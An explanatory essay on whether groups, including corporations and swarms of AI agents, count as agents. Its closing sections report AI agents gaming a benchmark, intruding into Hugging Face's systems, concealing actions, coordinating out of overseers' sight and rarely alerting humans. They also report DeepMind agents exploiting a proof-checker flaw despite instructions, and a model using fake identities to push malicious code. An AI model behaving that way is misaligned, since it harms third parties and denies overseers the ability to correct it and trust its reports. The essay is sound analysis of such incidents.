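Some of the argument is only about words. Caulfield and Laufer (2019) complain that writers on business ethics and corporate criminal law too often reduce corporate moral agency to "subtle semantics, attenuated fictions, poor analogies". They link this to both fields' strong commitment to holding corporations responsible. Someone who is already sure that a company must answer for an oil spill has a motive to define agency so that the company has it. But people who reject group agents can still hold companies responsible. In another paper, Moen says he doesn't deny that we may be right to hold certain groups responsible, either instead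 of or alongside their members.

### Combinations of people and things

The French sociologist Bruno Latour thought it a mistake to look for agency inside any one person or thing. He rejected both slogans in the American debate over guns, "guns kill people" and "people kill people". An angry man who means only to hurt someone may kill them if he has a gun. On Latour's account, the actor is then the combination of man and gun, rather than the man as he was before or the gun as it lay in the drawer. He also wrote that it is the US Air Force that flies, not its B-52 bombers, because flying takes runways, fuel and crews as well as aircraft.

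Latour counted anything that makes a difference as an actor. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) quotes his remark that if only intentional humans can act, it is hard to see how "a hammer, a basket, a door closer, a cat" could. By his definition, the wire behind the clerk's button is also an actor, because cutting it would change the chance of an evacuation as much as her refusal to press the button would.

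The political theorist Jane Bennett applied a similar idea to the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. American and Canadian investigators found that high-voltage lines in Ohio had sagged into trees that the power company FirstEnergy had failed to trim. The company's alarm software had stopped working earlier that afternoon without its operators realising. As each line failed, more current moved onto the others, and most of the final collapse took only minutes.

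Bennett described the blackout as the work of an assemblage, a loose working group of very different things that no member directs. This one included generators, trees, computer programs, laws, profit motives and the electric current itself, which took paths no operator had chosen. She thought that each contributed to the blackout and that none, human or not, could have produced it alone.

One objection is that this view erases the difference between doing something and being involved in it. The trees were involved in the blackout, but FirstEnergy's managers neglected their duties, and calling both of them agents seems to leave out that most important fact. Timaite and Castelle cite a political version of the objection by the sociologist Monica Casper, who warned that attributing agency to nonhumans can deflect attention from the people who hold power.

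Bennett accepted that her view weakens blame, but she thought we could still look for the sources of a harm and that people should ask whether to withdraw from assemblages likely to cause one. Followers of Latour can say that his broad definition is a rule for research, under which an investigator shouldn't decide before starting that the software or the trees don't matter.

Both replies are sensible, but they implicitly reintroduce the distinction. Bennett's advice to withdraw applies only to people, since trees can't follow advice. In the terms used earlier, the trees had influence over the blackout but no control. They didn't select which cities went dark, and they would have grown the same way if the company had moved the lines. We can accept Latour's observation that a man with a gun has powers that neither has separately, and Bennett's that no single part explains the blackout, without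 concluding that either combination has goals.

### Agency as something people attribute

Timaite and Castelle want a view that distributes agency without neglecting accountability, and they find it in linguistic anthropology, where researchers study how people describe one another's actions. Samoan grammar, for example, can mark the boy in "the boy threw the rock" differently from the boy in "the boy fell", which is evidence of whom speakers regard as an agent. On this view, agency is a status that people give or refuse one another, so the anthropologist Laura Ahearn thinks it is a mistake to ask how much agency someone has.

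N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means being able to control one's behaviour, design it for a purpose, and anticipate how others will react. Accountability means being open to praise or blame, having a right to act, and having a duty to act. These elements can belong to different parties. In a self-driving car, for example, the person behind the wheel may have to answer for movements that a company designed.

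Timaite and Castelle then compared six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six included control and purposeful design of behaviour, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any accountability, namely a duty to return favours. Timaite and Castelle see the same omission in recent talk of "increasingly agentic" AI, and suspect that it suits companies that want the public to blame the model instead of them.

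Timaite and Castelle also criticise experiments in which researchers look for deception by language models. If the prompt tells a model what it wants to achieve, the researchers have already treated it as an agent with instructions to follow, so it isn't surprising that they find one. Timaite and Castelle compare these researchers to the diviners of the Azande people in Central Africa, who look for the witch who caused a misfortune. But the comparison is a criticism only if the diviners can be wrong, and they couldn't be if agency were only a matter of attribution, because a person whom everyone took for a witch would then really have caused the misfortune.

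Enfield and Kockelman's scheme avoids this problem, because flexibility doesn't depend entirely on what others think. Fourie describes a cyber-security test in which, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model created several fake identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a software project to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. The model seems to have adapted its behaviour to other people's reactions, whatever status anyone has given it. Accountability is a separate question, and Fourie observes that nobody has ascribed the unauthorised actions in other incidents disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic to any particular agent, whether a company or the developers who set up the tests. The attribution view therefore explains well how people settle who must answer for an event, but less well what happened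 before they did.

### The emissions software

Suppose a carmaker's diesel engines pass the official emissions test but pollute heavily on the road. One engineer wrote code to detect when a car is on a test bench, because only two wheels turn there and this makes the stability control malfunction. Another wrote a mode that cleans the exhaust less, to protect the exhaust filter. A third was given a specification that asked for full cleaning "under certified conditions", and used the first engineer's code to recognise those conditions and the second engineer's mode the rest of the time. Managers set the targets for cost and emissions but never read the code, and a company official told the regulator that the cars complied.

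In the invented case, nobody ordered or understood the whole. Volkswagen's 2015 scandal was different, since courts later convicted employees who had known about the deception.

| View | Who acted | What to make of "the company cheated" |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Each employee, who answers only for her own conduct | Shorthand for what the employees did |
| Velasquez | The employees, each carrying out her own intentions | False as a moral charge; some employees may have been negligent |
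| Ludwig | Everyone who contributed, including the official who spoke for the company as its proxy | True if it means that they produced the result between them, but they didn't intentionally cheat together |
| Moen | The employees, responding to their targets and to one another | A useful fiction |
| Pettit | The company, if it forms and acts on consistent judgements of its own and the software carried them out | Possibly true, even though no employee meant to cheat |
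| Latour | The combination of engineers, code and test bench | Too narrow, because the code can cheat only where there is a test to recognise |
| Bennett | An assemblage that also includes exhaust gases, sales targets and testing rules | One part of the story, which shouldn't stop us from looking at the rest |
| Timaite and Castelle | Whoever regulators, courts and customers hold to account | True once they treat the company as answerable, though they may later turn to the engineers |

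## Testing whether a group is an agent

Pettit and Moen could settle some of their disagreement by looking at how groups behave, but they would first have to agree on a test. The behavioural approach offers one, which treats a group as an agent to the extent that we can predict its actions by assuming it is rational and has goals.

### The intentional stance

The approach goes back to Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's parts. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, so we can expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing anything about its circuits. From the intentional stance, we work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess program can safely predict that it will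 take an undefended queen, even though they can't follow its calculations.

For Dennett, a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing them to it, and nothing more is required. His view is easy to apply to groups because, like List's, it doesn't depend on what a system is made of. But a useful test has to exclude cases like a rock on a slope. We can correctly predict the rock's path by saying it "wants" to reach the bottom, although we could predict it just as well by looking at the slope.

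### Acting differently when the effects change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it will not change if someone widens the pipe. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit will change that price if it learns that its customers have become more price-sensitive.

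The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

| Situation | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Chance of cheese if it heads left |
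|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| The cheese is usually on the left | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| The mouse usually slips the wrong way | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A mouse that has learned about either change will start heading left. But if someone moves the cheese once without the mouse noticing, it will still head right, and we can't infer from that what it wants.

The same kind of experiment can separate an agent's goals from its means. The mouse responds to changes in the ice only because the ice affects its chance of getting cheese. If it got the same amount of cheese in either square, it would stop responding to the ice. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, enough experiments of this kind will reveal which parts of a system make decisions and what goals those decisions serve.

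This definition is stricter than List's, which a thermostat barely meets. If an engineer rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on as the room gets colder. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say the same about most programs that learn by trial and error, because these programs usually stop adapting once training ends. Some organisations may be similar. A night office that follows a fixed rule about alerts will not adapt when the rule starts causing delays, but the office together with a board that revises the rules might.

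### From the members to the group

Kenton and colleagues define single agents. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) extends their definition to groups by comparing a detailed model of the members with a simpler model of the whole group.

The detailed model is a causal game, a diagram of who decides what, what each member knows, what is left to chance and what each member cares about. Every item in the diagram has a mechanism, the rule that produces it. The mechanism behind a decision is the member's policy, which can respond to changes in other mechanisms, as the mouse's policy does when the cheese moves.

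Jørgensen and colleagues mostly define a rational response as the best response, which is the policy that gives a member the highest expected utility given everyone else's policies and the rest of the situation. A member counts as an agent with a particular utility function only if it responds in this way in every situation the model allows, including ones that never arise.

In the simpler model, a single decision-maker can stand for several members. Two translations connect the models. One converts what the members do into what the group does, and the other converts changes to the members into changes to the group. The simpler model is a valid causal abstraction of the detailed one if

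the translated result of changing the members = the result of making the translated change to the group.

Suppose we persuade some members of a committee to care more about safety. We can let the members respond and see what the committee decides, or we can work out how much more the committee as a whole now cares about safety and ask what a single rational agent with those concerns would decide. If the committee is an agent, both methods will give the same answer for every change in its members that we know how to translate into a change in the committee's concerns.

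A shared goal isn't enough to pass this test. In a version of Hi-Lo that Jørgensen and colleagues analyse, a single agent choosing for both players would always pick High for both. But two players who only respond to each other can get stuck on Low, so the single agent is not a valid abstraction of the pair. The pair passes if each player chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt. Two team reasoners would presumably pass too.

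### The actor and the critic

Actor-critic programs, a common design for learning by trial and error, have two parts. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's goal is to get a high prediction from the critic, and the critic's goal is to predict accurately, so neither has the goal of maximising the reward itself.

For illustration, suppose the actor can pull a left or a right lever. The left lever opens a green door with probability 0.2, and the right lever opens it with probability 0.7. Otherwise a red door opens. There is a reward behind the green door with probability 0.9 and behind the red door with probability 0.1. An accurate critic will predict a reward probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for the left lever and 0.66 for the right one, so the actor will pull the right lever.

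Now suppose someone swaps the rewards behind the doors. Once the critic has learned of the swap, its predictions are 0.74 for the left lever and 0.34 for the right, and the actor switches to the left. A single agent that wanted the reward would have made the same choices as the actor, both before and after the swap. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the choices match for every combination of probabilities, so a reward-maximising agent is a valid abstraction of the actor and critic together.

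The result solves a puzzle about incentives. Applying an earlier method for reading incentives off such diagrams to each part separately suggests that neither part has an incentive to influence which door opens. Yet the program as a whole behaves as if its goal were to open the door with the reward. A safety inspector who checked only the two parts could miss this overall goal, which matters most. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested treating the program as a single agent, but they did not show why this was legitimate.

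The proof assumes that the critic predicts perfectly. If the critic badly overrates the left lever, the actor will keep pulling it and the program will no longer behave like a reward-maximiser. The example is also a modest case of group agency, because the simpler model leaves out the critic and keeps the actor's choice unchanged. A better test is whether hundreds of people who want different things can be modelled as one agent.

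### Countries as agents

For that, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is their own country's pollution and Q is the total for all five. Citizens benefit from pollution at home, up to a point, and suffer from the total. The numbers a, b and d differ from person to person.

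The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences by lowering a, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how much each country would pollute once all the countries had responded to one another. In the simpler model, each country is a single agent with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in their country's preferences. They tested its predictions on 500 new examples and compared them with a forecast that pollution would not change.

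| Voting rule | Error when treating countries as agents | Error when forecasting no change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their utility functions, and the country picks the pollution level with the highest total utility for its citizens. A system of payments makes honest reporting each citizen's best strategy. The sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as each individual function, with the parameters a, b and d added together. The country therefore behaves exactly like an agent with that summed utility function, and the small remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning.

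In median voting, the country adopts the level preferred by the citizen in the middle. A tax may put a different citizen in the middle, but in a country with a hundred or more people, the new one will usually prefer a similar level. The country's choices therefore shift gradually, much as they would if a single agent had changed its mind a little.

A random dictator is one citizen, drawn by lot, whose preferences decide the country's policy. Before any change, the citizens' values of a ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and the tax or campaign lowered them by at most 0.1. The draw could therefore affect a more than the change the network was meant to track. Each dictator may be rational, but the country has no stable preferences for the network to learn. No utility function could make it strictly best to draw lots between two levels of pollution, because at least one of the levels would be at least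 as good on average as the lottery.

A country that kept the same dictator throughout would pass the test easily, because its utility function would be hers. Similarly, the board in the earlier example that let A decide everything was consistent but had no mind besides A's. The behavioural test can't distinguish such a board from a group with a view of its own. Moen could accept every number in the table and still say that only the citizens think. Dennett would reply that if treating the country as an agent predicts what it does, there is no further fact for them to argue about.

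The 95% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a forecast that a tax will change nothing is easy to beat and the researchers gave their simpler model a utility function of the right form. A harder test would compare that model with one that predicts pollution directly from the citizens' average preferences, without attributing any goals to the country. Jørgensen and colleagues call the simulation a proof of concept and say they put simplicity before realism.

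### Doesn't everything maximise something?

A common objection to the behavioural approach is that we can describe anything as pursuing a goal. If we say a rock cares about nothing, then lying still is as good for it as any other action, and it counts as perfectly rational. Jørgensen and colleagues accept this, but point out that such a description rules nothing out and so predicts nothing. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two situations, which excludes the rock because it does the same thing in every situation.

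This condition is easy to meet. An office that rewrites its rules whenever a new manager arrives, with no purpose anyone can identify, could count as a non-trivial agent. Its policy changes, and if we again say it cares about nothing, every set of rules is a best response. To exclude the office, we also have to ask whether the goal we attribute to it narrows down what it will do next. The voting simulation did this by fixing the form of the countries' utility functions in advance and testing the predictions on new cases.

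Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups can't be non-trivial agents. If no member changes their policy in response to changes elsewhere, the group won't either. This result requires that every change in the simpler model corresponds to some change among the members, and that the simpler model doesn't lump together situations the members treat differently.

The last proviso matters because a careless description can make a group look as if it is adapting to its circumstances. Suppose the clerks in an emergency office always evacuate people for fires and always keep them indoors for gas leaks. If we record both as "emergencies", and the share of fires rises from 30% to 80%, the office will seem to have become much more willing to evacuate people, although no clerk has changed how they respond.

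A result like this could be useful for AI safety. One proposal for supervising advanced AI has two systems debate a question in front of a judge, which works only if they don't secretly cooperate. A proof that the pair can't form a group agent would be reassuring. So far the proposition covers only members that never adapt, and Jørgensen and colleagues describe it as a first example of the theory they want.

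### The choice of frame

Whether a member adapts can depend on how we describe it. After a language model's training has finished, its policy never changes if we treat everything it reads as input, so a group of such models meets the proposition's main condition. But if we treat what the model has read so far as part of its policy, the policy changes with every message and the proposition doesn't apply.

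In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that this problem is general. They start from four conditions for agency, taken largely from Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that applying any of them requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. They call the set of four choices a reference frame.

| Condition | What the observer has to choose | Example |
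|---|---|---|
| The system has a boundary | What belongs to it | A stick can count as part of the person using it or as part of the surroundings |
| It is the source of its actions | Which causes to include in the model | A wall seems to fall by itself if the model leaves out the wrecking ball |
| It has goals | Which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat that always gives 20° could have the goal of doing so |
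| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule responds to its inputs, but the rule stays the same |

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their causal method finds agents only relative to the variables that someone has put in the model. For groups, the hardest choice is often where to draw the boundary. A company can be defined with or without its contractors, its owners and the software that sets its prices, and it may have different goals under each definition.

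Some answers are still better than others. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it from the train or from the platform, but each choice gives a definite speed. Similarly, someone repairing a faulty critic has to treat the actor and the critic as two agents, while someone predicting which door the program will try to open does better to treat them as one. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest we might choose one by how well it predicts and explains, which brings us back to Dennett. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave an exact definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work.

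Frame-dependence causes little trouble when all sensible frames give the same result, as with the clerk and the rock. For groups, the results often differ, so anyone who says that a group is an agent should also say where they drew its boundary and which of its changes they counted as adapting.

### Measuring synergy

Other researchers look for synergy, which is information that a group's members have only jointly. For example, suppose you win a prize if two tossed coins match. Seeing one coin gives you no information about whether you have won, so you need to see both.

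Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for emergent coordination in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing a guessing game. Each agent names a number, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether their total was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know how many agents are in the group. If the total is 10 too high and every agent lowers its guess by 5, the total falls by 50 and ends up 40 too low. The group does better if some agents change their guesses while others keep theirs the same.

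Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. The agents in the first received only the rules. Those in the second also had a persona, with a name, an occupation and a personality. Those in the third had a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. One of Riedl's measures was

synergy = what the group's error now tells us about its next error − the sum of what each agent's guess now tells us about it.

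A positive value means that we can predict the whole's future better from the whole than from its parts, even when we add up the information from each part. After Riedl corrected for bias, the typical value was above zero in all three conditions. But only about 3.5% of individual groups had a score that was statistically significant at the 5% level, which is no more than we would expect by chance, so the finding depends on tests that pool many groups.

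The instruction to think about others had a clearer effect. The guesses of three agents taken together helped to predict the group's next error only when the agents had this instruction. Agents also took on more distinct roles when they had personas, and even more distinct ones when they had the instruction as well. Yet groups solved the puzzle about equally often in all three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that the agents had in common) predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better. This suggests that members have to work toward the same goal as well as contribute different things.

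Of four other models, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 did about as well as GPT-4.1, but the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept overshooting in both directions. Qwen3 sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about what the other group members might be thinking. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study used only one task.

A group can have either synergy or agency without the other. The two coins have perfect synergy with respect to the prize, but they have no goals, and Riedl notes that very simple systems can have synergy. Ten identical agents that always make the same good choice might be easy to predict as a single agent, but they have no synergy, because anyone who knows how one behaves already knows how the rest do. Riedl's measure also relies on records of what the agents did, without changing their goals to see how the group responds. It can show that a group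 is more than a collection of separate parts, but we need experiments like the ones with the mouse to find out whether the group has a goal.

### Agents made of agents

Some AI safety researchers want a more ambitious theory of what they call hierarchical agency. A department consists of people, a company of departments and an economy of companies, and it can be useful to treat several of these levels as agents at once. The theory would describe every level with the same kind of mathematics. It would allow a company to have beliefs that its employees don't share, and goals about those employees, such as keeping them loyal. It might even define what it means for a whole to treat its parts well. Supporters hope that it could do for agents made up of other agents what game theory did for conflict and cooperation, but nobody has produced it yet.

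Causal abstraction supplies part of what they want, since Jørgensen and colleagues model a country and a citizen as the same kind of object, each with a policy and a utility function. But the country in these models responds directly to its actual situation and has no beliefs that could be mistaken, so the theory doesn't cover a company that pursues a sensible goal while relying on a false report.

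A more cautious proposal from 2026 calls teams, companies, markets and the scientific community "macroagents". A macroagent is a process that optimises for something and has agents among its parts. We can describe it by its parts, its shared memory and the rules that govern how the parts interact. A market's memory, for example, includes prices and records of who owns what, and its rules include the enforcement of contracts. The market optimises for producing things that people will pay for, although few people in it have that aim.

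Despite the name, most macroagents are not agents on this view, except perhaps a few that are extremely coherent. The proposal therefore lets us describe what an organisation is pushing towards without deciding whether it has a mind. It is less clear which groups are agents. Jørgensen and colleagues mention markets as something we might treat as a group agent, and a market would pass their test if treating it as one predicted how it would respond to a new tax. On the macroagent view, a market would need to be more coherent than that, but the proposal doesn't include a threshold.

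Enactivists require an agent's norms to come from its own need to survive, and some of them exclude current language models on such grounds. The behavioural test doesn't depend on where a goal comes from. The actor-critic program passes it although nothing is at stake for the program, and a group of language models could pass it even if none of its members were an agent in the enactivist sense.

Enactivists can also answer Abel and colleagues that a living cell builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, so an observer doesn't have to decide where the cell ends. A honeybee colony comes close to this, with guards at the entrance and workers that keep the nest warm. A company arguably does too, because it has to earn enough to pay the people who keep it going. The five simulated countries have nothing comparable, since they would exist however much they polluted.

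The two approaches are useful for different purposes. Forecasting what a group of AI agents will do next requires knowing which goals predict its behaviour, whether or not the group has interests of its own. Even perfect prediction would not be enough to establish whether it has such interests.

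## Groups of AI agents: the Hugging Face attack and the DeepMind experiment

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September Google DeepMind published a study of 100 agents that set out to prove mathematical conjectures. Some cheated, and others reported the cheating. Both groups left long written records, so we can compare the rival accounts of agency with what happened inside real groups.

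### How the OpenAI agents found one another

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI started tens of thousands of them from 7 July and meant each to work alone. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the required way, and the agents that looked for another way to pass had usually been given one of these tasks. The evaluation organisation METR investigated with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents came across one another and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. They broke the rules of the test, intruded on other companies' systems and tried to hide some of what they did. About 95% ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is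 publicly available.

The main message board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent stuck on an impossible task asked whether anyone had an idea. It called itself PHASEONE10841, after the task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. PHASEONE10841 didn't realise that it had started the board, and concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. It was partly right, because other agents had set up a smaller board about five hours earlier.

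Nobody told these agents to organise, but calling their cooperation spontaneous would be misleading. Understanding AI reports that, according to OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message one another and encourages them to reach goals together. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain these agents' cooperation. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

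OpenAI's technical report dates unexpected communication between the company's agents to May, before the July board. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes another incident in mid-June, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on a German wiki to help one another with a task.

### Leaders, assignments and rules

On the morning of 9 July a second agent with the same task found the board. It named itself PHASEONE[big] (the brackets mark a part that OpenAI redacted) and asked its predecessor, PHASEONE10841, for full notes, promising to give credit. It also had a much larger budget, the amount of computing an agent may use before its run ends. PHASEONE10841 sent the notes because the new agent would run long enough to take over the research.

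PHASEONE[big] then sent out hundreds of assignments, and many of the agents that accepted them passed parts of the work on to others. METR estimates that PHASEONE[big] wrote about 20% of the assignments on the board at first and about 5% by 11 July. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work traceable to it. No agent had to accept an assignment, so any authority PHASEONE[big] had was real rather than formal.

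Leadership changed when the attack on Hugging Face began. An agent called JAN183411 made a technical breakthrough on 11 July and quickly became one of the main coordinators, assigning others to separate "lanes" of work. PHASEONE[big] also assigned some work, but seems to have lost interest when the agents it had sent found nothing useful for its own project.

The agents also made rules for shared work. They used "HOLD" and "STOP" to tell others to wait and "VETO" to block a proposal, and an "owner" had the sole right to change a particular file. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner, B, wasn't answering. Another member, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how a third agent had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. B later thanked D for taking over.

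Other agents followed the rules only in form. One announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and went ahead when none came. Another complained that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. On 13 July, after an agent admitted to accidentally impersonating another, some began to sign important messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents did this, though one acted on a signature without checking it.

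### Refusing, joining and giving up a run

METR counted 533 agents as active on the board during the attack, and over 90% of them took part. It analysed 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found that 97 were seeking information about how the test scored them. Only 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or something similar. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not check these classifications in detail.

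Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen access but wouldn't shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. Far more often, agents noted the problem and carried on, as did one that explained, "task impossible, peers doing it".

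METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered telling a human. It found between three and six, and none of them did so. Some thought reporting wasn't their job or saw no way to do it, while others took their concerns to the board as if it were the proper authority. Venkatesh Rao, in an essay written with the help of AI, describes a case from OpenAI's account. An agent had recognised the attack as unauthorised harm, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a deadline, although nobody had given the second agent the right to authorise anything.

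Some agents gave up their own runs for experiments that might help the rest. PHASEONE[big] often appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes put heavy pressure on them. One recruit had promised to run an experiment but tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that the result could save hundreds of others. The recruit then considered fairness and the value to the group, and apparently decided to go ahead.

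This looks like team reasoning. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 5% chance of passing, and that an experiment that would end its run would raise the chances of 300 other agents by 0.1 percentage points each. The group can expect to gain 300 × 0.001 = 0.3 passes and lose 0.05. An agent that asks what "we" should do will therefore volunteer, though it would not if it cared only about its own score.

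Agents often put a low value on their own runs because they mistakenly thought the scorer would fail them for something they had already done, whatever they did next. One that still had a very large budget wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." As METR understands it, the scorer did not check for this, so agents like this one may have given up runs they could still have passed. But the agent that had first proposed a certain kind of experiment called off its own shortly before the end, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

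### The limits of the investigation

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, could remove non-public information from the report, and let them quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators couldn't run the internal model themselves. Their transcripts account for well over 95% of the relevant messages, but come only from agents that used the board, so the investigators could learn little from them about the thousands that never found it.

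The investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and METR warns that it would "often uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent it was studying. That could make the group look more coordinated than it was, so the counts of messages and participants are more reliable evidence than the accounts of the agents' motives. A word like "sacrifice" in an agent's reasoning also doesn't establish that the agent felt anything.

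### The DeepMind experiment

Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind described their experiment in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026). They gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in a formal language that a computer can check, and instructed them not to cheat. According to tbreak, all the agents ran on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the same core instructions, and differed only in a randomly assigned persona as a specialist in some area of mathematics. Clark reports that the agents had a public bulletin board, private messages and a shared library, which automatically published every proof that the checker accepted.

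In 57 minutes the agents solved 37 of the problems. One agent then found a flaw in the checker, and within another 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34. Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups.

| Group | Share | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the ban on cheating |
| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and warned others, complained or boycotted the task |
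| Unaware solvers | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

Each problem closed once an agent submitted an accepted proof, so honest agents kept losing problems to agents that cheated and worked faster. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* quotes an honest agent that switched to cheating. It had seen others go unpunished and decided that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff".

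The library and messages that spread the cheating also let agents discover and report it. One whistleblower examined the library, warned three peers privately and declared a boycott. Another confirmed the flaw, refused to use it, posted a public warning and quit. Some agents cheated and also sent the organisers suggestions for fixing the checker. None of this stopped the cheating, because agents couldn't remove a false proof or penalise whoever had submitted it, and nobody read their complaints during the run.

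The same division into cheats, converts and whistleblowers appeared in other runs. The Indian Express reports that Paglieri and colleagues want developers to give agents open, monitored channels, along with graduated penalties and a say in the rules, because agents without legitimate channels will create hidden ones. The OpenAI agents did create hidden channels, and very few of them resisted. But the two groups also differed in model, task and training, so we can't tell how much the open channels contributed to the whistleblowing.

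### Five descriptions of the same events

The main accounts make different predictions about dissent, how one agent takes over from another, and what the group remembers.

| Description | Dissent | Handover | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many agents cooperating | Members refuse, argue and bargain | The successor asks and the predecessor agrees | Messages from others, which a reader may doubt |
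| One agent in many copies | Little, once all copies have the same information | One copy continues where another stopped | Notes to itself |
| A group agent | Members may disagree, but the group settles on a position | Posts outlast the agents that hold them | Records that bind the group until it revises them |
| Swarm dynamics | Matters only if it changes what others do | Unnecessary, since newcomers react to what they find | Traces that attract more agents |
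| An act of OpenAI | Matters if it reaches staff who can stop the tests | Makes no difference to who acted | What the company's staff and records contain |

The OpenAI agents' messages fit the first description well. They asked for notes, thanked one another, vetoed proposals and argued over who should give up a run. METR also found a few explicit trades, in which agents offered help in exchange for help. Small teams like B and D's come close to having the interlocking plans Bratman describes. But 700 agents can't have known much about one another's plans. And if they were separate agents with separate tasks, we still need to explain why so few refused.

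### One agent in many copies?

Part of the explanation is that copies of a model share weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and tend to react alike to the same situation. Two OpenAI agents independently invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed to leave out essential context. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misbehaviour may also be correlated across copies.

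Reacting alike doesn't make the copies one agent, any more than learning from the same manual makes two clerks one person. The DeepMind agents shared their weights and most of their instructions, yet some boycotted a project that others were exploiting. Some whistleblowers had seen exactly how the cheating worked and still refused to cheat, while other agents with the same knowledge used it. This makes it hard to argue, in defence of the single-agent view, that the agents differed only because they had seen different things.

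Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates that groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents also waste much of their work by getting in one another's way. On his scale, 1 means that ten times as many agents do ten times as much work, and he puts these groups between 0.5 and 0.7. If output grows as the number of agents raised to that power, ten times as many agents do only about 3 to 5 times as much. Ord finds his estimate close to economists' estimates for human teams. The copies clearly didn't work together effortlessly, but this doesn't refute the single-agent view, because some tasks are hard to divide even for one mind.

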